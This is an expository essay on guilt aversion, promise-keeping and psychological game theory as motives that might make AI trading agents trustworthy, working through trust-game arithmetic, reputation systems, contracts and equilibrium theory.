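# Guilt aversion and promise-keeping as motives for AI agents

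## Trust between agents and the case for motives beyond payoff

Guilt aversion is the motive to avoid giving other people less than one believes they expected. Promise-keeping is the motive to do what one said one would do. Economists use both to explain why people often cooperate when cheating would earn them more and nobody could punish them for it. The two motives now also matter for the design of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks for a person or organisation, the agent's principal), because these agents have recently begun to bargain and trade with one another. Strangers might be able to deal safely with an agent that has either motive, but such an agent might also be easy to exploit.

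Some of this trade already happens. In *Project Deal* (2026), copies of Anthropic's language model, Claude, bought and sold the belongings of 69 Anthropic employees for a week. They struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and no agent went back to its human for approval. In Anthropic's sequel, *Project Swap* (2026), agents haggled over books for employees in six offices. Trust was easier in these experiments because the people behind the agents were colleagues. After the first one, they met to hand over the goods, so anyone whose agent had cheated would have had to face the victim. That deterrent is missing when an agent deals once with a stranger's agent.

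### A trust game

A small game between a truster and a trustee isolates the difficulty. The truster moves first and either stays out or trusts. If she trusts, the trustee either cooperates or takes.

| What happens | Truster receives | Trustee receives |
|---|---|---|
| She stays out | 5 | 5 |
| She trusts, he cooperates | 10 | 10 |
| She trusts, he takes | 0 | 14 |

The amounts are in dollars and come from an experiment that the economists Charness and Dufwenberg ran at the University of California, Santa Barbara, and reported in *Promises and Partnership* (2006). The truster's 10 is an average, because when the trustee cooperated, a die roll decided whether the truster got 12 (five chances in six) or nothing.

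The die represents luck, which can hide whether someone made an effort. Suppose a client pays a contractor 14 for a project that will bring in 14 however little he does. If he works hard, at a cost of 4 to himself, there is a five-in-six chance that the project brings in another 12. A client who only breaks even therefore can't tell whether her contractor was idle or unlucky. Economists call this hidden action, and it is why she can't enforce a contract that requires him to work hard.

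If both players care only about money, the trustee will take once he is trusted, because taking gives him 14 and cooperating gives him 10. The truster can predict this, so she stays out and gets 5 instead of trusting him and getting 0. Both finish with 5 when both could have had 10.

Taking is wasteful, because the trustee gains 4 and she loses 10. Oddly, his freedom to take hurts him too. She never trusts him, so he never gets the 14. If he could give up the option of taking, and she could see him do it, he would earn 10 instead of 5.

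If the truster thinks he will cooperate with probability *p*, trusting is worth 10*p* to her on average, which is more than 5 whenever *p* is above one half. Anything that gives her good reason to raise her estimate above one half makes both of them better off.

### Payoffs, utilities and beliefs

The argument so far assumed that the players want only money. Game theorists distinguish a player's material payoff from his utility. In *Belief-Dependent Motivations and Psychological Game Theory*, a survey of the field by Battigalli and Dufwenberg (2020), material payoff is what a player receives, typically money, while utility represents what he prefers overall and therefore tries to maximise. The two are the same for a selfish trustee but differ for one who would feel bad about taking. If feeling bad would lower his utility by more than 4 units, he cooperates, even though the material payoffs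 in the table are unchanged.

Some motives beyond one's own payoff depend only on the outcome. A trustee who dislikes unequal splits only needs to compare the two payoffs, 0 and 14. Guilt also depends on what the other person expected. Battigalli and Dufwenberg give the example of a traveller who takes a taxi in a foreign country and tips exactly what she believes the driver expects, because she would feel guilty giving less. The same tip can therefore make her feel guilty in one country but not in another. Motives like hers are called belief-dependent, and a game whose utilities include them is called a psychological game.

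A first-order belief is what one player thinks another will do, such as the truster's estimate *p* of the probability that the trustee will cooperate. A second-order belief is what one player thinks another believes. The most important one here is β, the trustee's estimate of *p*. Suppose the truster thinks the trustee is 80% likely to cooperate, but the trustee guesses that her estimate is 60%. Then *p* is 0.8 and β is 0.6. He has underestimated her trust in him, but he has to act on β because he can't observe *p*.

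A selfish trustee cares only about his own payoff, so β doesn't affect his choice. He takes when β is 0.6, and he would also take at 0.1 or 0.99. For the same reason, talk achieves nothing between selfish players. Suppose the trustee can tell the truster, before she decides, that he will cooperate. This message is cheap talk, meaning that it is free to send and binds nobody. It changes no payoffs, so he will still take if she trusts him. He also has reason to send it whatever he intends, because he gets 14 if she trusts him and he takes, but only 5 if she stays out. The truster therefore learns nothing from the message and stays out.

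Belief-dependent motives complicate that conclusion. A promise might raise the truster's estimate *p*, the trustee might notice and raise β, and if he is averse to guilt, taking would then feel worse to him than it did before he spoke. As Charness and Dufwenberg point out, talk between such players is cheap only if one holds their beliefs fixed, and changing beliefs is what talk is for. (Their participants did in fact cooperate more often when trustees could send messages.)

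### Repetition, reputation and contracts

People seldom rely on conscience alone, and the simplest of the well-known ways to get selfish players to cooperate is to repeat the game. Suppose that after each round there is a chance δ of another, and that the truster trusts until the trustee first takes, then stays out for good. A trustee who takes gets 14 once and 5 in every later round, while one who keeps cooperating gets 10 each time. Cooperation is the better plan as long as δ is at least 4/9. This requires the truster to find out that the trustee took, which the die makes difficult. The players must also not know which round is the last. If they did, the trustee would take in that round, so the truster would stay out of it, and the same reasoning would then rule out cooperation in the round before.

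Language models respond to repetition much as the theory predicts, though imperfectly. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had six models play four games of this general type, including a version of the trust game in which both players move at once. They told each model to maximise its own points. In a single round with no further arrangement, every model except GPT-4o, the oldest, defected almost every time. Average payoffs covered only 7% of the gap between the payoffs from universal defection and universal cooperation. Repetition with the same partner raised this to 59%. Recent models given that instruction therefore behave much like the selfish trustee of the textbook, and they cooperate more when they expect another round.

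When an agent deals with a stranger only once, δ is zero. Reputation can substitute for repeated dealings if the next stranger can see how the agent treated the last one. In Tewolde and colleagues' tests, reputation did less well than repetition, reaching 32% when models saw their partner's recent record and 23% when they also saw the records of the partner's earlier partners. Those models at least had accurate records. Outside the laboratory, a record gives an agent a reason to behave well only if the agent can't get rid of it.

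*Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models reputation as a stock of capital that brings in business. At each point, the agent can serve customers honestly or take part of the value passing through its hands, abandon its name and start again under a new one. A firm that did this would face lawsuits or exclusion from the platform, but a program whose owner nobody can identify may face little more than having to register again and slowly rebuild a record. A good reputation gives the agent something to lose, but it also brings in more value that the agent could steal. Whether reputation keeps the agent honest therefore depends on how much it would lose by starting again.

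Faking an AI agent's reputation can currently be very cheap. The most ambitious public attempt at a reputation system for AI agents is ERC-8004, a set of open registries on blockchains where anyone may list an agent and clients may rate it. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected every entry on three blockchains up to May 2026 and found more than 170,000 registered agents, most of them placeholders. The median cost of faking or wrecking a reputation was about five and a half cents on one blockchain and under half a cent on the other two. Between 59% and 91% of reviewers, depending on the blockchain, behaved like coordinated fakes. With the suspect reviews removed, 16% of rated agents on one blockchain and 87% on another had no valid feedback left. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) proposes a better design, which builds an agent's reputation from verifiable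 credentials that come from many issuers and that an outsider could audit. But on a registry like ERC-8004's, an agent meeting an unknown counterpart would learn next to nothing from the counterpart's rating.

The remaining option is a contract that makes the trustee hand over more than 4 whenever he takes, so that he would cooperate out of self-interest. Contracts were the most effective arrangement in the CoopEval tests, at 80%. Mediation, in which players may hand their decision to a third party whose plan everyone knows in advance, came next at about 70%.

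Anthropic wrote after its marketplace experiment that legal frameworks for models that transact on people's behalf "simply don't exist yet", which slightly overstates the legal obstacle. UNCITRAL, the United Nations body for international trade law, has drafted a Model Law on Automated Contracting (2024), under which a contract does not fail merely because no human reviewed it. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, what an automated system does counts as the act of the person who uses it. But a model law has no force until a state enacts it, and even a valid contract is of little use to a truster who has lost ten dollars to an agent when she can't find its owner or prove what it did.

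Software might be able to enforce agreements between agents without the courts. In *Scaling Trust* (2026), the British government research agency ARIA sets out a plan to fund tools that could let agents commit verifiably to future actions. In one early project, language-model agents that did not trust each other negotiated agreements and then wrote them as smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that carry out the agreed terms automatically. Samuele Marro, who led the work, says in ARIA's *Benchmarking automated mechanism design* that agents can do in seconds what takes companies months. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) found that contracts negotiated by the agents themselves could produce more cooperation than ordinary trading in a game of bargaining and navigation.

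What a program can enforce depends on what it can observe. In the trust game it can't observe effort, but it might observe results. Suppose it holds a deposit from the trustee, who forfeits it whenever the truster ends up with nothing. A trustee who takes always loses the deposit, while one who cooperates loses it one time in six, through bad luck. Cooperating becomes the better choice only when the deposit exceeds 4.8, and a deposit of that size costs an honest trustee 0.8 on average. Gatta and colleagues find a similar tension in their model, where a larger stake deters cheating but can also make honest work more expensive. The scheme also assumes that the program learns the truster's true result. If it has to rely on her report, and she receives the forfeited deposit, she has a reason to report a failure every time.

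Despite these problems, contracts may well be enough for deals with checkable results. Tewolde and colleagues prefer such arrangements on principle, because they work among agents that care only about themselves and don't depend on every developer choosing to train a considerate model. The case for building in a motive is strongest in the remaining cases, where agents with disposable identities meet only once and nobody can verify afterwards what the trustee did.

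### The argument in four premises

The proposal is to change what the trustee wants so that he cooperates even when nothing external compels him to. The argument for using guilt aversion or promise-keeping to do this depends on four premises.

1. An agent with the motive cooperates where a payoff-maximising agent would not.
2. The agent's partners can tell that it has the motive.
3. Developers can build the motive so that it holds in situations the agent has not met before.
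4. Others cannot turn the motive against the agent.

If all four are true, agents with the motive make better partners and are not easy to exploit.

In the trust game, the trustee cooperates only if some motive reduces his utility from taking by more than 4 units. Guilt aversion and promise-keeping would do this under different conditions. A guilt-averse trustee loses more utility from taking the higher his β, so he might cooperate with a truster who he thinks is counting on him and take from one who he thinks expects nothing. A trustee who simply minds breaking his word loses utility from taking only if he has given his word.

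The premise about recognition is needed because the truster moves first. If she can't distinguish a trustee with a conscience from one without, and thinks most trustees have none, she stays out and the conscience gains its owner nothing. If she trusts him anyway, his conscience lowers his payoff by 4. The agent's principal receives these payoffs, so the motive is worth having only when it changes how other people's agents treat his own.

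Building the motive is partly a technical matter, and researchers have tried it. *Theory of Mind with Guilt Aversion Facilitates Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes learning agents that lose reward whenever they believe they have let a partner down. This penalty applies in the games where the agent trains, but the third premise concerns how the agent behaves later, with different stakes and partners and without the penalty.

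The worry behind the last premise goes back to the start of the theory, when Charness and Dufwenberg asked at the end of their paper whether people manipulate the guilt of others for their own ends. They suggest that an author might hint to a journal's referees that he expects his paper to be accepted. They also mention a San Francisco restaurant that handed its guests a card, in six languages, explaining that good service in the United States earns a tip of at least 15%. Exploitation here means getting an agent to give up material payoff by playing on its motives, with no matching gain to the agent or its principal. A trustee who forgoes an extra 4 has not been exploited if his willingness to do so is why he was trusted, since he ends up with 10 instead of the 5 he would have had otherwise. But he has been exploited if the truster tells him after the work is done that she had been counting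 on 13, and he hands over another 3 to avoid feeling guilty.

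## How beliefs enter a player's utility

Suppose a truster tells the trustee after the work is done that she had been counting on 13. This changes only his beliefs about her, not any payoff, yet he may now want to hand over another 3. Ordinary game theory can't describe his response, because it makes a player's utility depend only on the outcome. *Psychological Games and Sequential Rationality* (Geanakoplos, Pearce and Stacchetti, 1989) lets utility also depend on what players believe.

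"Psychological Games and Sequential Rationality" opens with a woman who will send a man either flowers or chocolates. He likes both, and she enjoys surprising him. If she thinks he expects flowers, she sends chocolates, and vice versa. She can't settle on either gift, because he would come to expect it and she would then prefer the other. In the only equilibrium, she sends each with probability one half. In an ordinary game where only one player moves and has finitely many options, some option is always at least as good as the rest. Assigning a fixed payoff to each gift therefore can't reproduce her situation.

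A game form specifies who the players are, what each can do, and what material payoffs follow. A psychological game is a game form plus utilities that depend on beliefs. Battigalli, Corrao and Dufwenberg point out in *Incorporating Belief-Dependent Motivation in Games* (2019) that people ordinarily use "game" to mean the game form, since the rules of chess don't include the players' temperaments. The rules of the trust game can therefore produce many psychological games, depending on who plays.

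An ordinary Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player would gain by departing alone. *Expectation vs. Reality* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues, 2024) formally states two conditions for the psychological version. First, beliefs must match play, so that everyone correctly expects what the others do, correctly believes that the others expect it, and so on. Second, given those beliefs, no player would do better with a different strategy. In the trust game, the first condition means that *p*, β and the true probability that the trustee cooperates are equal.

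An example shows how the two conditions work together. Bob can act boldly or timidly while Ann watches, and he cares what she expects of him. If she thinks he will be bold with probability α, his utility is 2 − α from boldness and 3(1 − α) from timidity. If she is sure he will be bold, boldness gives him 1 and timidity 0, so he is bold and her belief is correct. If she is sure he will be timid, boldness gives him 2 and timidity 3, so he is timid and her belief is again correct. At α = ½ both options give him 1.5, which makes a third equilibrium. Bob gets 3 in the timid equilibrium and only 1 in the bold one, but he can't move from the bold equilibrium to the timid one by acting timidly, because that doesn't change what Ann expects.

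### Beliefs that change during play

In the 1989 theory, the only beliefs that could affect a player's utility were those he himself held before play began. Battigalli and Dufwenberg argued in *Dynamic psychological games* (2009) that this restriction ruled out much of what people care about, and they built a more general theory.

The trust game shows why the timing of beliefs matters. The trustee chooses only after the truster has trusted him, so he can revise his beliefs in light of her move. If she is rational and wants money, she trusts only when *p* is at least one half. Once she has trusted him, β should therefore be at least one half too, whatever it was at the start. A theory in which only initial beliefs affect utility leaves out this revised β, which is the one he would act on.

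Battigalli and Dufwenberg also let utility depend directly on other people's beliefs. A doctor may care how anxious a patient is, and the anxiety depends on what the patient believes. For guilt, this is mostly a convenience. One can write the trustee's utility in terms of the truster's actual *p*, which the trustee doesn't know, and average it over his guesses about *p*. The result is the same as writing the utility in terms of β.

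The truster's own plans also affect whether the trustee lets her down. Suppose she could destroy her share after he cooperates, and had planned to. She then expected to end up with nothing, so he doesn't let her down by taking everything, even if she was certain he would cooperate. The 2009 theory can make predictions without assuming that the players have reached an equilibrium.

### Where ordinary methods fail

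The standard way to solve a game with successive moves is backward induction, which means working out what the last player would do, then what the previous player would do, expecting that move. The selfish truster reasoned this way when she concluded that she should stay out.

Backward induction can't determine what a guilt-averse taxi passenger will tip, even though she is the only player who moves. A selfish passenger would tip nothing, but this passenger's tip depends on what she thinks the driver expects, as well as on the money in her wallet, the payoffs and how strongly she feels guilt. Requiring beliefs to match play doesn't settle the amount either. If the driver expects 3 and she knows it, she tips 3 and his expectation is correct, but the same holds for any other amount from 0 to everything in her wallet. Every possible tip is therefore an equilibrium, whereas a selfish passenger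 has only one.

Belief-dependent motives can also remove equilibria. In a game from the survey by Battigalli and Dufwenberg, the first player can stay, which gives both players 5, or reach for more. If she reaches, the second player either takes, leaving her 1 and himself 9, or gives, leaving her 9 and himself 1. If both players are selfish, the game has an equilibrium in which she stays because he would take.

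Suppose he wants to repay kindness with kindness and unkindness with unkindness. Whether reaching was kind depends on what she expected. If she thought he would take, she gave up 4 so that he could have 9. If she thought he would give, she was trying to get 9 for herself and leave him with 1 instead of 5. When this motive is strong, he wants to surprise her, giving if she expected him to take and taking if she expected him to give. He therefore can't be certain to give or certain to take in equilibrium, because she would foresee it and he would then want to do the opposite.

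The arithmetic comes from a model that Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger published in 2004. A player's kindness is the payoff she believes she is giving the other player, minus the average of the lowest and highest payoffs she believes she could have given him. If she thinks he will take with probability *q*, the kindness of reaching is 4*q* − 2, which ranges from −2 to 2. His own kindness is 4 if he gives and −4 if he takes. His utility is his payoff plus *r* times the product of the two kindnesses, where *r* measures how much he cares about reciprocity. With *r* = 1, he is indifferent between giving and taking only when *q* = ¾. In equilibrium she therefore expects him to take with that probability. Her expected payoff from reaching is then 3, so she stays if she cares only about money.

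*Incorporating Fairness into Game Theory and Economics* (Rabin 1993), which gave the first formal model of reciprocity, shows the opposite effect, where a game gains an equilibrium. Two people choose separately between the opera and a boxing match. If they end up together, the one whose favourite it is gets 1 and the other gets ½. If they end up apart, both get 0. Selfish players can settle on either event. If reciprocity is strong enough, there is also an equilibrium in which each goes alone to their own favourite. Each believes the other is denying them a payoff of 1 out of spite, and gives up ½ to retaliate. Rabin finds that when payoffs are large, the equilibria are roughly those of ordinary game theory, presumably because players would have to give up too much to act on spite.

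The oddest difference is that what players learn after the last move can matter. In an ordinary game, such information comes too late to affect anyone's choice, so theorists seldom specify it. Battigalli and Dufwenberg's survey illustrates why it can matter with a simplified version of Douglas Bernheim's 1994 model of conformity. People's favourite shades of clothing are spread evenly from 0 (dull) to 2 (bright), and the fashionable taste is 1. Each person loses the square of the distance between the shade he wears and the shade he likes, plus the square of the distance between 1 and what onlookers believe his taste to be.

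In one equilibrium, everybody wears shade 1. Onlookers learn nothing from that shade, so they guess that its wearer has average taste, and they assume that anyone in another shade has an extreme taste of 0 or 2. A man whose favourite is 1.8 loses 0.64 by conforming and at least 1 by dressing differently, so he conforms. But suppose onlookers will discover his true taste afterwards. He then loses 0.64 in reputation whatever he wears, and would lose another 0.64 by conforming. He therefore wears 1.8, although his options and their material consequences have not changed.

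The die in the trust game has the same effect on a trustee who minds letting people down only if they blame him for it. If he thinks the truster is certain he will cooperate, he can take without being blamed, because she will put her zero down to bad luck. She can blame him if someone tells her afterwards what he did, and Steven Tadelis has found in experiments that this kind of information changes behaviour. An AI agent with this motive would be of little use in deals where nobody can check what the trustee did, which are the deals that most need a conscience.

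### Motives that need only outcomes

Ordinary game theory can represent many decent motives. An altruistic trustee who values each dollar for the truster at 50 cents gets 10 + 5 = 15 from cooperating and 14 from taking, so he cooperates. A trustee who dislikes inequality, and loses 30 cents of utility for each dollar by which he is ahead, gets 10 from cooperating and 14 − 4.2 = 9.8 from taking (treating the truster's average payoff as certain), so he also cooperates. Neither calculation contains β, so we can model these trustees by replacing the payoffs with the new utilities and using backward induction as before.

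Keeping one's word for its own sake belongs in this group because the record of what happened includes whether the trustee promised. The group excludes keeping a promise because the other person now expects it, since that motive depends on β.

An agent with an outcome-based motive, such as altruism, doesn't have to estimate anyone's expectations, and a partner can't influence it by misreporting them. It also can't adjust to those expectations, so an altruist cooperates just as readily with a truster who expected nothing as with one who was relying on him.

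### Whose belief matters

Guilt, reciprocity, anger and concern for one's image all depend on beliefs, but on different ones.

| Motive | Whose belief | What it is about |
|---|---|---|
| Guilt | The partner's, before the agent acts | The payoff the partner will get |
| Reciprocity | The partner's, when the partner acted | What the agent would do in reply, and so whether the partner meant well |
| Anger | The agent's own, at the start | The payoff the agent will get |
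| Image concern | An onlooker's, once play is over | What the agent did, or what kind of agent it is |

Guilt and reciprocity are easy to confuse because either could make a trustee cooperate and both depend on what the truster expected, but they respond to her expectations in opposite directions. A guilt-averse trustee becomes more willing to cooperate as β rises, while a reciprocal trustee becomes less willing. A truster who expects him to take believes she is giving him 14, and one who is sure he will cooperate believes she is giving him only 10, compared with the 5 he gets if she stays out. Under the kindness formula, the kindness of trusting is 4.5 − 2*p*, where *p* is the probability she assigns to his cooperating, so it falls from 4.5 to 2.5 as her confidence grows. Confident trust looks more like self-interest, and he feels less need to repay it. A truster who convinces the trustee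 that she is certain he will cooperate therefore gives him more reason to do so if he is guilt-averse and less if he is reciprocal. A developer who wanted a "considerate" agent would have to decide which of these motives to build.

Reciprocity also depends on what else the partner could have done. Suppose a proposer can offer an even split of 5 each or a greedy split of 9 for himself and 1 for the responder. The responder can reject the greedy offer, which leaves both with nothing. The greedy offer is unkind because an even one was available. If it had been the only possible offer, the formula would give a kindness of zero, and a purely reciprocal responder would accept it. A responder who dislikes inequality would treat the offer the same way in both cases.

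Anger can also lead to rejection, but through the responder's own expectations. In a model by Battigalli, Dufwenberg and Alec Smith, a player's frustration is the amount by which the payoff she expected at the start exceeds the most she can still expect. A responder who was sure of an even split and receives the greedy offer has a frustration of 5 − 1 = 4. A responder who expected the greedy offer has no frustration and accepts it. A frustrated player's response depends on whom she blames. In the model's three versions, she blames everyone, only those whose actions could have prevented the disappointment, or only those who she believes intended it.

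There is some evidence that frustration has to be felt before it affects a choice. Battigalli and Dufwenberg report an experiment by Aina, Battigalli and Gamba in which responders rejected greedy offers more often when they were facing one than when they committed to a response in advance. If responders were motivated only by a dislike of inequality, they would be expected to reject such offers equally often in both cases.

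The best illustration of image concern is an experiment in which people rolled a die in private and were paid the number they reported, with a six paying nothing. If everyone were honest, each number would be reported about 17% of the time, and if everyone were purely selfish, all the reports would be fives. In fact 35% reported a five and 25% a four. Martin Dufwenberg and Martin A. Dufwenberg explain this with a model in which people dislike being thought cheats, and lose a fixed amount of utility for each unit by which an audience believes they exaggerated. If the audience trusted everyone, a false five would arouse no suspicion, so everyone would report five. But the audience would then infer an average exaggeration of 2.5, and anyone who loses more than 2 per unit would do better to report zero. So people who care enough about suspicion will, on the whole, lie a little. When the audience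 can see the roll, the model predicts that each person either tells the truth or lies as much as possible, and Gneezy, Kajackaite and Sobel found that behaviour shifted in that direction.

These motives also differ in how much of the situation an agent has to understand. Battigalli and colleagues call guilt game-independent, because it depends only on a payoff and an expectation of that payoff. Reciprocity, anger and the dislike of seeming to cheat are game-dependent, since they refer to particular actions, intentions or inferences. That is a point in favour of building guilt into software. An agent that trades in many settings could use the same guilt formula in each, though estimating the expectation might be hard in all of them.

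### Limits of the theory

The trustee has a belief about *p*, the truster has a belief about his belief, and so on without end. The general theory of 2009 allows utility to depend on this entire infinite sequence, but hardly any application needs it. Battigalli and colleagues let utility depend only on first-order beliefs, the player's own and other people's, so a player deciding what to do needs no beliefs above the second order. This covers every motive in the table except some versions of blame. A trustee who fears blame, for instance, cares what the truster will conclude about what he had expected to do to her, which takes a third-order belief.

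Having many equilibria is a more serious problem. A trust game that Battigalli and Dufwenberg analyse has three when the trustee is guilt-averse. In one, the truster trusts him and he cooperates. In another, she expects him not to cooperate, so she stays out. In the third, both think there is a 40% chance that he would cooperate, which isn't enough for her to trust him. Two of the three therefore end with no trade, even though he is guilt-averse and she knows it. Those two disappear if he infers from her move, as above, that she expects cooperation. How far he can rely on that inference depends on how confident he is that she is rational and didn't trust him by mistake.

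It is also unclear why players should be in equilibrium. The usual defence is that people learn from experience what others do, but in a psychological game they would need to learn what others believe, which nobody observes directly. Agents that meet only once have no chance to learn about each other. Equilibrium assumes that players' beliefs are correct, which can produce absurd results. In the standard equilibrium for games with successive moves, players never revise their view of each other's intentions, so Bob may be unkind to Ann after she is unexpectedly generous, because he still believes she meant him harm. Battigalli and colleagues call the assumption of correct beliefs "very questionable" and offer alternatives that do without it.

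Equilibria are also harder to compute, because the utilities depend on the probabilities being solved for. Kwiatkowska and colleagues knew of no software that could compute these equilibria before they extended PRISM-games, a program for checking the behaviour of systems with several agents. They tried the extended version on several cases, including traffic scenarios involving human behaviour.

Some critics object that a theory with so many motives and equilibria can fit any result. Battigalli and Dufwenberg reply in their survey that psychological game theory, like ordinary game theory, is a language for building models, and that particular models make testable predictions. The die-roll model supports this reply, since it could have failed when the audience was allowed to see the roll. But the theory doesn't yet predict which motive will be active in a given situation, which they describe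 as a large and mostly unexplored question.

Every model they know of also assumes that players stay rational and calmly weigh guilt or anger against money. The theory can't yet represent how anger and anxiety can impair people's reasoning, or how an opponent who knows this may provoke them on purpose. A program that subtracts a guilt penalty from its reward may fit the rationality assumption better than a person does, but it would be unsafe to assume the same of a language model that learned from human writing.

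## Guilt aversion defined

The taxi passenger who tips what she thinks the driver expects is acting on what Battigalli and Dufwenberg (2007), in *Guilt in Games*, call simple guilt. In their model, an agent's utility is his own material payoff minus a penalty for disappointing his partner:

utility = own payoff − θ × max(0, τ − partner's payoff)

Here τ is the payoff the partner expected before play began, and θ is the agent's guilt sensitivity. An agent with a θ of 0.5 would give up 50 cents to reduce his partner's disappointment by a dollar. He gains nothing by giving her more than she expected. Each dollar the taxi passenger tips reduces her guilt by the equivalent of θ dollars, until the tip reaches what she thinks the driver expects. She therefore tips exactly that amount if θ is above 1, and nothing if θ is below 1.

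The full definition counts only the part of the shortfall that the agent could have prevented. Battigalli and Dufwenberg's 2006 draft of *Guilt in Games* explains that nobody can be guilty of what other people did. Leaving out the unpreventable part doesn't change the agent's choices, because that part is the same whatever the agent does.

### When a guilt-averse trustee cooperates

In the trust game, a truster who trusts expects 10*p* on average. The trustee knows only β, so he concludes that taking would leave her with 10β less than he thinks she expects. If we treat her average payoff of 10 from cooperation as certain, taking is worth 14 − 10θβ to him and cooperating is worth 10, so he cooperates when θβ exceeds 0.4.

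Suppose θ is 1 and β is 0.3. Taking is worth 14 − 3 = 11, so he takes. If a message then raises β to 0.7, taking is worth 14 − 7 = 7, so he cooperates. The message might be his own promise, which he thinks she believed, or her claim that she is counting on him, which she could exaggerate.

| Guilt sensitivity (θ) | He cooperates if β is above |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | No value is high enough |
| 0.5 | 0.8 |
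| 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.2 |

When θ is below 0.4, the trustee doesn't feel guilty enough to give up the extra 4, even if the truster is certain that he will. When β is zero, he takes the extra 4 however large θ is.

Nobody can observe θ directly, which makes the model hard to test on a single person. *Promises & Partnership* (Charness and Dufwenberg, 2004), an early draft of their study, assumes that guilt sensitivity varies between people and is unrelated to β. A higher β should then make cooperation more common, because more people will have a θ above the threshold.

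A trustee who cooperates to avoid guilt never feels it. Battigalli and Dufwenberg remark that economists find this natural, while psychologists mostly study guilt that people experience. Looking for signs of guilt in people who behave well would therefore be a poor way to test whether guilt aversion motivates them.

### Self-fulfilling expectations

When θ is 1, cooperation and betrayal are both equilibria. If both players are sure that he will cooperate, β is 1 and taking is worth only 4 to him, so he cooperates and she trusts him. If both are sure that he would take, β is 0 and taking is worth the full 14, so he would take and she stays out. She avoids the loss only because she can refuse to deal with him. If she had no choice, he would take, she would get nothing, as she expected, and he would feel no guilt.

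Guilt can support good outcomes, but it doesn't rule out bad ones. Battigalli and Dufwenberg prove that when players move simultaneously and don't randomise, and chance plays no part, every equilibrium among selfish players is also an equilibrium among guilt-averse ones. This is because everyone in such an equilibrium receives what they expected, and a player who deviated would gain no money and could only disappoint others.

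Their model of contributions to a common fund shows that this can allow many outcomes. Suppose four people can each pay into a fund, and every dollar contributed returns 40 cents to each of the four. Someone who keeps a dollar back gains 60 cents and costs the other three $1.20 in total. If everyone's θ is at least 0.5, any combination of contributions, from nothing to everything they have, is an equilibrium as long as everybody expects it. If everyone's θ is below 0.5, nobody contributes.

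Jensen and Kozlovskaya (2016), in *A Representation Theorem for Guilt Aversion*, attribute part of this problem to the formula's fixed exchange rate between money and guilt. They define the price of a clear conscience as the money a person would give up to reduce his guilt by one unit. Starting from axioms about people's preferences, they prove that the formula is right only if this price stays the same however rich or guilty the person is. They think it more realistic that the price rises in proportion to income, which they prove is equivalent to replacing the agent's own payoff in the formula with its logarithm.

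The change matters in the dictator game, where one player divides a sum of money between himself and a passive recipient. Under the original formula, every possible gift is an equilibrium if θ is at least 1, so no observed gift could count against the model. Under the logarithmic version, the divider won't give so much that he keeps less than 1/θ, whatever the recipient expects. If he has 10 to divide and a θ of 0.2, only gifts from 0 to 5 are equilibria. The logarithmic version fits the evidence better. In Christoph Engel's review of 129 dictator experiments, the average gift was 28% of the money, and fewer than a tenth of participants gave more than 60%. But the logarithm only narrows the range of equilibria, which still includes giving nothing.

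### What trusting reveals

In the trust game, a selfish truster trusts only when *p* is at least 0.5, so if she trusts, the trustee can infer that β should be at least 0.5 too. Taking is then worth at most 14 − 5θ to him, which is less than 10 for any θ above 0.8. If she knows that his θ is above 0.8 and that he will reason this way, she can safely trust him, and the equilibrium in which she stays out disappears. Dufwenberg calls this reasoning psychological forward induction.

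The more she gave up by trusting him, the more he can infer about what she expected. If staying out had paid her only 1, he could infer only that she thought cooperation at least 10% likely, and his θ would have to exceed 4. If staying out had paid nothing, he could infer nothing about her expectations from her trust.

The trustee must also know that the truster is selfish and risk-neutral, as Battigalli and colleagues assume in their analysis of a similar game. An altruistic truster might trust him while expecting very little. If she valued each of his dollars at 50 cents, staying out would be worth 7.5 to her and trusting would be worth 7 + 8*p*, so she would trust him even if she thought he was only 7% likely to cooperate.

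He must also keep believing that she is rational, even if her trust surprised him, and think that she trusted him on purpose. If the truster is a program that accepts every offer, its acceptance is no evidence of what anyone expected. An accidental move matters less in Battigalli and colleagues' version of guilt, where τ also depends on what the truster planned to do. A truster who meant to stay out expected 5, so taking would still leave her 5 short, and a θ above 0.8 would still stop him.

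Finally, the truster needs to think that the trustee is probably sensitive enough to guilt. In Battigalli and colleagues' example, he is either strongly or weakly guilt-averse, and she thinks the strong type is somewhat more likely. She trusts him, and he cooperates only if he is the strong type. If players learn only from experience and don't reason about each other's beliefs, her move no longer determines which equilibrium they reach. A truster who always stays out never learns that a strongly guilt-averse trustee would have cooperated, so she may keep staying out indefinitely.

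### Guilt from blame

Simple guilt depends on what happens to the partner. Battigalli and Dufwenberg also model guilt from blame, which depends on what she concludes about the agent. After play, she estimates how much he meant to let her down, and he loses θ times her estimate. The two motives have the same equilibria when two players move simultaneously without randomising and there are no chance events, because each player can then infer from their own payoff any harm the other did. The equilibria can differ when the partner can't tell who or what caused her loss.

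In one of Battigalli and Dufwenberg's examples, Cleo has $2, and Ann and Bob each decide separately whether to steal from her. A lone thief gets 2, and two thieves get 1 each. Suppose Ann and Bob both have a θ between 1 and 2, and Cleo expects to keep her money. Under simple guilt, neither steals if each expects the other to abstain, because a lone thief would gain 2 but lose 2θ to guilt, which is more than 2. Under guilt from blame, at least one of them would bear no more than half the blame for a theft, because Cleo sees only that her money is gone. That person would gain 2 by stealing alone and lose at most θ to guilt, which is less than 2.

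Fear of blame can even lead an agent to cause harm that he could have reduced without any loss to himself. Another of their examples could describe an investment adviser who privately learns whether an investment will pay the client 8 or nothing, which were equally likely beforehand. He can choose a safe asset that pays 2 instead. The client expects him to invest in every case, and so expects 4 on average. If the investment is going to fail, an adviser with simple guilt chooses the safe asset, because the client then falls short of that expectation by 2 instead of 4. An adviser who minds only blame may invest anyway, because a client who received nothing would put it down to bad luck, whereas one who received 2 might suspect that the adviser had passed up a payment of 8.

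### Hard cases

Simple guilt doesn't protect a partner who expects nothing, so a guilt-averse agent may prefer to keep expectations low. Battigalli and Dufwenberg's survey describes an example by Nielsen and Sebald in which Ann can take an exam either on the morning after Bob's birthday party or two weeks later. If Bob knows about the later date, Ann would feel guilty about missing his party. If he doesn't, he accepts the exam as a good excuse and doesn't expect her, so she would rather he never found out. Keeping expectations low can help an agent whose partner can't opt out, but it doesn't help the trustee in the trust game, because a truster who expects less than 5 stays out.

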